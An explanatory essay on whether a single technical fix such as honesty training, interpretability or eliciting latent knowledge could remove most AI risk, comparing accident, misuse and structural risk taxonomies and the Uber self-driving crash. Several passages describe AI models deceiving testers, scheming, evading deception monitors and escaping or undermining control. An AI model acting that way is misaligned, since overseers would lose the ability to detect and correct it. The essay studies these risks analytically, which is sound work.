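# Accident, misuse and structural risk: how much of AI risk could one technical solution remove?

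## The claim that one technical solution would remove most AI risk

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as a specified person or group intends. The group may be a system's developers, its users or humanity as a whole, and a system aligned with one of them can act against another. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. To make a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own), they run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can yet work out from those numbers what the finished model will do in a situation that training did not include.

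Many researchers in the field worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that could never fall would count, even if everyone survived it. One much-discussed route is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it.

Some researchers hold that one technical advance would remove most of the risk of catastrophe from AI (the single-solution claim). They usually have in mind an advance in AI honesty, such as a way to detect deception, to train systems that cannot deceive, or to extract what a system knows. The claim is attractive because several safety measures depend on systems not hiding their aims. Developers test a system before release, monitor it in use and retrain it when it misbehaves. A system that conceals its aims can pass the tests and behave well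 under monitoring, and retraining may only make it better at concealment. A reliable way to expose hidden aims would repair all three measures.

### An AI that cannot deceive

The boldest version of the claim comes from a contributor to an online forum on AI safety, who argued that making AI systems incapable of deception would basically solve the whole safety problem. In this scenario, people could ask a system whether humanity would go extinct if the system were free. If the true answer were yes, the system would have to say so, and governments and companies would find it politically easy to agree not to deploy it. Meanwhile, its makers could bargain with it, since it could not lie about the terms, and get enough work out of it to solve alignment. If they distrusted the work, they could ask the system whether they were right to. If they still had doubts, they could ask it to design successors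 with a proof of honesty that a human could follow.

The same writer thought the advance was feasible, arguing that today's models are mostly honest by default and that honesty is relatively simple to train for. The writer also listed difficulties, including that small lies tend to grow and that crowds often want their leaders to lie to them. The writer concluded that the advance would make the chance of catastrophe low, but not zero.

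An honest system reports what it believes, but it can wrongly believe that its own release is harmless. When it correctly reports a danger, much still depends on whether people act on the report. Another participant in the discussion imagined a company that gives between 1 and 10 percent of its resources to safety and whose deception monitors go off constantly. The staff discard the worst outputs and keep using the model. They then try various training methods and keep those that make the alarms less frequent. After enough rounds, they have selected a model that is still deceptive but that the monitors fail to catch.

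Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped found modern deep learning, has made a similar claim more carefully. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a design called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Engineers label most of the training text as things that somebody said, and a much smaller set, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The predictor learns to explain why people said what they said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor can use this as evidence about those people, and users can separately ask it how likely it is that the Earth is flat.

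In mid-2026 a team led by Bengio published the formal argument as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's announcement of the paper, titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the central property as "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers. Training does not encourage this and penalises the miscalibrated probabilities it would require. The team concludes that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

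LawZero also says the argument does not cover deliberate human misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or the safety of larger systems that act in the world and include the predictor. So Bengio is optimistic about the technical problem but does not fully hold the single-solution claim. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that he is confident people can build AI without hidden goals. In the same interview, he said a technical solution alone is insufficient, because someone could turn even a safe method into "a tool of domination". He told 80,000 Hours that he proposes a coalition of governments, bound by a treaty with verification, to deal with racing and the concentration of power.

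### Seeing inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, is another candidate. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, traced many separate worries about AI to the opacity of the models. He argued that developers cannot rule out deception or power-seeking because they cannot see the mechanisms that would produce them. In his account, opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent, because developers can find the prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help only by trying them. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such prompts systematically and map what dangerous knowledge it holds. If opacity is behind both problems, one technique could reduce both.

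Amodei wrote that interpretability would make many risks much easier to address, which is more modest than claiming it would remove them. He compared it to a medical scan, which doctors use alongside treatments, and expected developers to use it together with other training and alignment methods. He also wanted export controls on chips, to give the research more time. His argument about misuse applies when a developer wants to block harmful requests, but it is weaker when someone has full control of a model and wants the harmful help.

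Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, also emphasised deception when it announced its founding. It described strategic deception, in which a model outwardly seems aligned but is not, as a crucial step in many major catastrophic scenarios, and detection as the most important and tractable step towards dealing with it. By December 2026 its website included the line "Understanding scheming is what makes alignment solvable" under the heading *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Scheming here means that a model pursues its own goals while appearing aligned. Neither statement amounts to a claim that detection would remove most AI risk, because "many" scenarios may be a minority of them and making alignment solvable would not by itself solve it.

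### Eliciting latent knowledge

The most precise of the modest versions, and one of the oldest, comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to train a model to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. In their example, an AI system runs the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond, because the machinery is too complicated for the vault's owners to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's view so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

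Some of those plans will keep the diamond safe, but others will replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video will look just as good. Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. If people could ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on this latent knowledge, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick.

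The natural approach is to add a second component, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Trainers would teach it on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays truthful on harder ones. The difficulty is that two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. Its answer is what a person ought to believe.
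- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator, which answers honestly, give identical answers on every training case that people judge correctly, so they receive the same training loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). Their answers differ only where the video fools people, which is where the owners need the truth. When people mislabel training cases, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and so scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as richer training data and penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and for each one they found a conceivable case in which it would fail.

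They still had high hopes for a solution, which they thought might complete a plan for outer alignment, the task of finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. They also expected it to help with inner alignment, the task of making sure that the trained system pursues that reward and does not merely score well on it during training. But they stated that the plan, even if carried out perfectly, would not eliminate existential risk from misaligned power-seeking, since the last step might still produce a system that behaves well in training and seeks power after release. They called the problem "much narrower" than alignment and set aside matters such as the complexity of human values. Their method also would not by itself expose subtle manipulation, such as a cleverly chosen advertisement that changes a person's values over five years. Christiano put the chance that a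 worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

The report is also limited to one kind of danger. Christiano and colleagues describe every counterexample in it as leading back to a powerful AI that deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity. That is misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Even if a complete solution were central to preventing misalignment, we still wouldn't know how much of the total risk misalignment makes up.

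Later researchers have studied the problem experimentally. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to know a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, and to use it while denying that they knew it. A language model acting as an auditor then tried to work out the secret using various techniques, some of which read the trained model's internal state. A weakness of such tests is that the experimenters planted the secret. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used Chinese models whose censorship already leads them to give false answers. Three methods raised the share of truthful answers most reliably: removing the usual chat formatting, showing the model a few examples first, and training it further on general honesty data. Asking a censored model to judge its own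 answers detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model could. These are practical gains on real dishonesty, but they were achieved on models that lacked the incentive a scheming system would have to defeat the test.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, once believed that looking inside models was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025, in a reply prompted by Amodei's essay, he explained why he had changed his mind. Advocates of interpretability correctly argue that a sufficiently capable deceiver can produce whatever outputs its testers want to see, so its behaviour proves little. Nanda objected that they hold behavioural tests to this strict standard but not interpretability.

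He meant something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe when he said high reliability. Current tools fall well short of that. Models spread concepts across many neurons, and the methods researchers use to untangle them introduce errors and miss things. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their explanations against. Models seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits alongside some tidy structure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. The hardest task is proving that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Finding a mechanism for deception would show that something is wrong, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, and nobody knows whether understanding 99 percent of a model would be enough.

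One reader replied that people who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only the part they understood. Nanda answered that the untangled parts may not mean quite what researchers think, and that many individually sensible pieces might combine into something dangerous. He was less sure about the distant future, and said that large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that humans would not.

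Nanda still wanted interpretability research to continue, as one layer among several. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, takes little compute to run and can trigger a slower check that takes more. For example, two checks that each missed one deception in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were unrelated, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same cases. A mediocre method that misses different cases can therefore be more useful than a better version of an existing one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team gave up pursuing complete understanding in favour of work it could test on present-day models. He argued for a portfolio of methods again in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

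### The four premises

Nanda's objection concerns whether the technique would work. It does not touch the question of how much danger would remain if it did. The single-solution claim needs both points and two more besides:

1. Most of the risk of catastrophe runs through one kind of failure, such as a system that conceals its aims.
2. The technique removes that failure, even in systems more capable than any that researchers have studied.
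3. The developers who matter use the technique and act on its results.
4. Using it does not raise other risks enough to cancel the gain.

The claim fails if any one of these four premises is badly wrong. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and thought them independent, should give the whole claim about 41 percent. Most of the forum argument is about what honesty would make possible, with little support for the assumption that people would act on an alarming answer. The imagined company with its constant alarms is a counterexample to that assumption.

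Sorting imagined catastrophes by cause directly tests whether most AI risk comes from one failure. The cause may be an accident, in which a system behaved in ways its makers or users did not intend; misuse by people; or structural pressures among many actors, which changing any one actor would not have relieved. If much of the probability of catastrophe comes from cases in which no system deceived anyone, even a perfect detector of deception would leave that risk in place, unless aligned AI then helped people deal with it, as defenders of the claim argue it would.

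The causes also matter for the other premises. A company that fears an accident has its own reasons to install a detector, while a ruler who wants an obedient AI for a coup may welcome a detector that shows when the AI is disloyal to him. The same detector would then lower the risk that the AI turns on him but raise the risk that the coup succeeds.

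## Accident, misuse and structural risk defined

Researchers first sorted AI risks by cause into two categories, accident risk and misuse risk. In a typical accident, a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do damage or seize power, for example by faking a video of a politician or turning a self-navigating drone into a bomb. Researchers worried about accidents worked on making systems more robust and easier to interpret, while those worried about misuse discussed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful systems away from people who might abuse them.

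Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts who use this division tend to look only at the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. The analysts then propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and it sometimes ends with neither a culprit nor a malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, in which analysts also examine the incentives and circumstances that people act under.

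### Whose behaviour would have to change

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the three perspectives by asking whose changed behaviour would have made the harm much less likely:

- **Accident:** an engineer's, if the engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious.
- **Misuse:** a malicious person's, if that person had had different motives or incentives, or no access to the technology.
- **Structural:** no single agent's, because the risk would have stayed about the same whichever one of them had acted differently.

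They compared the structural case to an avalanche. A particular event triggers the slide, but on a steep enough slope something else would soon have done so, and it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep.

The avalanche example also shows that the test concerns the level of risk rather than a single event. Keeping one skier at home prevents the avalanche they would have started, but it hardly changes the chance of an avalanche that winter. The test's result also depends on who counts as a single agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention engineers and malicious individuals, but someone could also treat a company or a government as one agent, which might change the category of the same case.

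The structural perspective covers causes that run in two directions. In one, AI changes people's incentives, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to take risks. For instance, if AI helps attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once it begins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include several economic harms here, such as monopolies that form because AI gives large companies an advantage, and job losses when replacing workers with machines becomes cheaper.

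In the other direction, existing incentives change how people build and use AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but he expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Legislatures and courts can change such incentives within a country through regulation and liability, but no authority has the legitimate power to change them between countries.

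When competition leads a developer to release an unsafe system, the harm still comes from that system, so a technical fix could prevent it if the developer used it. When AI instead changes the incentives of governments or companies, there may be no faulty system to fix.

### Railways and nuclear forces

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways, which on one prominent interpretation contributed to the First World War because armies had built their mobilisation plans on interlocking timetables. A government could not easily call up part of its army or wait to see what its neighbours did, so it had to mobilise quickly and completely. Many historians also think the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. If they are right, the railways worked as intended, nobody misused them, and more careful engineering would have made no difference.

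Historians disagree about how much the railways contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914. A. J. P. Taylor argued that the timetables played a central role because nobody could stop a mobilisation plan once it was in motion. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* sets out his argument and the reply that the conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. In *The Great Train Race*, Mitchell (1992) accepted that railways may not have led directly to war but argued that they quickened the rivalry between nations.

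Which category the First World War belongs in depends on what caused it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list six views about who caused the war, and in one version Germany caused it deliberately. If so, a different decision by one government might have prevented the war, and the railways were closer to a tool that an aggressor used. Applying the test to any case requires taking a position on its cause. That is difficult for 1914, which historians have studied for a century, and more difficult for catastrophes that have not happened.

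The nuclear example depends less on disputed history. Deterrence works only if a state can still strike back after a nuclear attack, so its enemies must be unable to destroy all its missiles, submarines and command systems at once. AI that collects and processes data better might let one state track a rival's forces closely enough to destroy them all at once. The rival might then escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the war more likely, even if it played no part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

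In this example the tracking software does what its owners want, and the owners may have no plan to attack. A more careful engineer would only make it track better. If one government decided not to build it, others still could. A deception detector would not help either, since the software hides nothing from the people who run it.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a simple technical accident. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake, and engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure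 to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes, finished its work nine months after their article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated account. The car had two emergency braking systems. Uber's own software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. By the time it detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only harder braking than Uber allowed could have prevented it. The software then held off braking for one second,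 a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The commentators who blamed the car's vision were therefore partly right.

The other system was Volvo's own, built into the car. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In these simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

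The evidence for competitive pressure comes mostly from people inside the company. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. About four months before the crash, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at an important demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator did not take over and other drivers were inattentive. But employees also described pressure to give the chief executive a smooth ride, and bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

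Both motives may have played a part. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on. This suggests the company could have solved at least part of the technical problem earlier if it had made it a higher priority.

Several people or bodies could have made the crash less likely by acting differently:

- The operator, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.
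- The engineers could have kept Volvo's brakes working, or written software that remembered where an object had been.
- Managers had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from cameras that faced the operator.
- Arizona could have required a safety review before it let companies test on public roads.

A change by the operator alone would probably have saved Herzberg, so under the test the crash looks like an accident. But replacing the operator would have done much less to reduce the risk of a similar crash. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cited research consistently showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Another operator, alone in the car at night, would have faced the same difficulty, and the unit's leaders would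 still have wanted to show progress. The crash therefore fits both the accident and structural categories. Competition does not explain everything, since Waymo and General Motors were developing self-driving cars for the same market, and no self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before this crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*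 (2023).

### Whether a foreseeable disaster is an accident

The NTSB published its findings as an accident report. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the findings but added a statement that the crash "was not an accident". He reasoned that accidents are unforeseeable, whereas this crash was predictable except for its exact time and place. Fortune (2018) had reported that an Uber manager warned executives about safety five days before the crash, writing that several backup drivers did not appear to have been properly vetted or trained.

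The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) made a similar objection about existential catastrophe in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argued that calling such a catastrophe an accident makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, and so excuses developers who should have known better. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and he thinks almost nobody wants that. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

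Several readers replied that people often blame each other for accidents. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while holding Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He later explained that he objected mainly to using "accident" and "misuse" as if together they covered everything.

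This dispute is partly just about how people use a word, but whether the developer foresaw the danger also affects adoption, the extent to which the developers who matter use a solution. A developer unaware of the danger would probably have welcomed a remedy that took little time or money. One who saw the danger and went ahead had some reason to, and may reject a remedy that takes more time or money for the same reason. A commenter in a related discussion borrowed a finer scale from the law, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Under the definition of accident risk used here, all of these except intended harm can count as accidents if the system behaved in a way its makers did not intend.

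Byrnes defended the distinction because he needed words to tell apart two cases in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, kills everyone. In the first, the people who switched it on wanted that result, and in the second they did not. Newcomers often assume that anyone who warns of extinction means the first case, even after repeated correction.

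Rob Bensinger, in the same discussion, also drew the line at whether the developers intended the bad result. If someone tried to become dictator with the help of an AGI but failed to align it, he would call the result an accident, because what the person wanted makes no difference if the system does something else. This is a sensible way to predict what the system will do, but it can mislead someone estimating what a technical solution would achieve. A working alignment method might have let this person succeed, like the ruler who wants an obedient AI for a coup, so counting the whole case as risk that alignment removes would overstate what the solution achieves.

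Byrnes agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AGI that does what its generals ask. The generals want to win and accept that people will die, and together the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes did not count this as an accident, since the systems followed their orders, or as misuse, since neither side need have been a bad actor. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome, and suggested that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. Another reader, David Johnston, applied the distinction to research priorities, suggesting that solving alignment would help with accidents but would leave structural risk in place.

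### Overlapping causes

Krueger recommended to his readers an earlier explanation of structural risk, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone. Clarke and Whittlestone saw structure primarily as a way of looking at any risk, and only secondarily as a category, so they thought it made no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They suggested asking how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They allowed that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warned that its boundaries would be vague.

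Clarke and Whittlestone describe the Uber crash as both an accident and a result of incentives. Their account of mass misinformation combines misuse with structural causes. Researchers release a language model partly because publication brings them prestige, and other people then use it to spread falsehoods. In a third kind of story, competent companies and governments with no bad intentions gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals. Clarke and Whittlestone count this as neither accident nor misuse.

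Clarke later became less attached to the categories. Replying to a critic in the comments, he wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could still call a failure an accident if it was mostly incompetence, misuse if it was mostly malice, and structural if it was mostly incentives. But he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean, and thought the labels added more confusion than they removed.

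If the categories name contributing causes, their shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose an AI system behaving in unintended ways contributes to seven of ten equally likely catastrophes, malicious people to four and competitive pressure to eight. The shares are then 70, 40 and 80 percent, or 190 percent in total, and it is true both that most of the risk involves accidents and that most of it is structural. Filing every catastrophe under one main cause makes the shares add up to 100 percent, but they then depend on the rule for choosing that cause, such as Bensinger's rule for the would-be dictator.

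The first premise of the single-solution claim, that most of the risk involves one kind of failure, is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, but it also proves less than it seems to. In the example, a technique that made AI systems behave as intended would be relevant to seven of the ten catastrophes, but how many of the seven it would prevent depends on what the malicious people and the competing companies would do with systems that worked.

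## Finer divisions of AI risk and where they place technical solutions

Since 2019, researchers have divided AI risk into finer categories, often to decide which dangers engineers should work on and which need laws or institutions. Their choice of categories affects how much of the risk a technical solution appears to address.

AI agents are systems that take actions on their own instead of only answering questions. A company that makes them might skip some of its usual tests because a rival is about to launch a similar product, then sell its agent to an electricity supplier. If the agent sent too much power through a transmission line, the line could burn out and leave a region without electricity. People could blame a faulty agent, a careless company or the race between the two companies, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. A larger disaster, even an existential catastrophe,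 could be just as hard to classify.

### Grouping risks by remedy

The division most directly concerned with technical remedies comes from the AI developer Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, considered only harms large enough to significantly harm humanity. Their team included Neel Nanda and also Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019. They grouped risks by the kind of measure that might prevent them:

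- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** several people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

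The team's technical work covers misuse and misalignment. It addresses misuse by trying to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, limit access to vetted customers and protect the model from theft. The team plans two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has no harmful goals. In case that fails, they also limit the model's permissions and monitor it closely, as they would an employee they did not trust.

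"Knowingly" here covers any reason for a harmful output that is present in the model or its training, even one the model could not put into words. In one of the team's examples, developers train a system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it only when they catch it trading on inside information. The system may come to believe sincerely that its trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment, but a detector that compared the system's statements with its beliefs would find no lie. Researchers might still find the fault inside the model, where some part may track whether anyone is likely to notice a trade. So even if misalignment made up most AI risk, a perfect lie detector would deal with only part of it.

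Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle mistakes. In their example, which resembles the imagined blackout, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. More capable systems would make fewer such errors. Developers can also keep AI out of the most dangerous settings, check each action before it is carried out, and release systems in stages. The team argues that such practices already make severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. It therefore considers severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

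This argument assumes that people keep using the practices. The team names military applications as a possible exception, because competition could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. The company in the blackout example is a civilian case of the same exception, since it skipped its tests to keep up with a rival.

The team's plan does not cover structural risks, which range from AI companions that distract people from human relationships to AI systems that gradually take over political and economic decisions. The team considers these risks much harder for a developer to address, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, and it thinks a single technical solution to all or most of them is unlikely. It still expects technical work to help. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow loosely worded standards, governments can write such standards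 into regulation.

### Overlaps and gaps

Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such a case, they recommend using the measures for both areas.

The most important gap is misuse by the developer. If the leaders of an AI company used their own system to seize power, they would be acting on the developer's intent, so their conduct would not meet the definition of misuse. The system would be doing what its developer wanted, so it would be neither misaligned nor mistaken. The harm would not be structural either, because the team describes structural risks as harms that nobody intends. A plan that relies on the developer to control access also does not protect against this kind of misuse.

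The division that Critch and Russell (2023) proposed in *TASRA* has a place for some of these cases, because it sorts harms by who is accountable for them. Critch and Russell borrowed the method of fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a disaster and ask a series of questions that between them cover every way it could happen. Their questions concern the people who created the AI:

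1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, the result was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed willful indifference.
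5. Were they acting for a state? Intended harm is state weaponisation if they were and criminal weaponisation if they were not.

This tree covers every case, including a government that builds AI to use against its own people. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case does not make a scheme useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do that too.

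Their scheme also handles ordinary misuse awkwardly. If a terrorist gets help from a company's chatbot, the questions about the creators concern the company, which did not intend the attack, so the case falls under one of the unintended types, depending on what the company foresaw. The tree covers the developer in detail but has no obvious place for a malicious customer. DeepMind's definition of misuse does include the terrorist, though it leaves out the developer.

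### Careless and indifferent companies

A technical fault can have the same physical effect whether the developer overlooked it or ignored it, but Critch and Russell recommend different remedies for the two cases.

When the result is bigger than expected, they want systems that can predict and limit their own effects. A system may also need to know roughly how many copies of it are running. Suggesting lunch in Central Park is harmless if one copy does it, but the park would fill up if a million copies did. When the result is worse than expected, they turn to alignment research. One method treats the system and its user as players in a cooperative game, where the system is unsure what the user wants and learns it from the user's behaviour. This gives the system less reason to deceive the user, because deception would spoil its own source of information. They caution that protecting a whole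 society is much more complicated than serving one person.

They describe addressing willful indifference as "primarily not a technological challenge". In their fictional example, a company's software learns to attract users by making them cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Outside auditors then find no proof of wrongdoing because the software is too opaque, and no law requires the company to make it intelligible. Better interpretability methods would help those auditors, so technology is still part of the remedy, but the company has no reason to use them on its own product without outside pressure.

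Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors trace catastrophic AI risk to four separate sources: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. By organisational risks they mean accidents caused by poor safety practices at the organisations that build and run AI. They present research on controlling AI mainly as a response to rogue AIs. For the other sources they emphasise limits on access, regulation, cooperation between companies and countries, and a strong safety culture.

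They also expect the sources of risk to worsen one another. A race might lead a company to spend less on information security, and one of its systems might then leak to someone with bad intentions. Under the same pressure, a research team might mistake general improvements in ability for progress on safety. A technical advance could help with one step in such a sequence and have little effect on the others.

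A good safety technique may not be enough even when a company uses it. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), AI organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. Normalisation of deviance means gradually accepting departures from safe practice, usually because earlier ones did no visible harm. The argument relies on a pattern common to three past technological disasters. Disasters alone cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one, so they give little idea of how likely the drift is. But it is easy to imagine in an AI company, such as the one from the forum discussion that kept retraining its model until its deception monitors no longer caught it.

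### Competition as a category or a condition

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023 and which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use three headings:

- Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control.
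- Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI, and the chapter covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Neither competition between developers nor negligence inside a company has its own heading among the risks. Bengio and colleagues say that competition makes the other risks harder to manage, because it can push companies to cut back on safeguards that take time or money. Someone who read only the headings could therefore attribute far more of the danger to faulty systems than the full text supports.

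The experts are also more cautious than DeepMind's team about engineering. They found that existing techniques make failures less common, but that no combination of them yet makes AI reliable enough for critical settings. The two views are compatible, since DeepMind's team discusses only severe harm and one of its measures is to keep AI out of critical settings. But an electricity supplier that has already connected an agent to its grid has given up that measure.

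Even loss of control, which looks like the most technical item on the list, has causes outside the system. Bengio and colleagues write that a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The danger of a setting depends on how critical it is (energy grids are one of their examples), what the system can reach from there and what it has permission to do. A solution to alignment would change the system's tendencies, but not where people deploy it. Somebody might also instruct an obedient system to undermine human control.

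The word "systemic" causes further confusion because European regulators use it differently. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that a European Union code of practice lists four systemic risks from general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Bengio and colleagues place nearly all of these under malicious use or malfunctions. The claim that technical safeguards can do much to reduce systemic risk could therefore be true under the European definition but false under Bengio and colleagues' definition.

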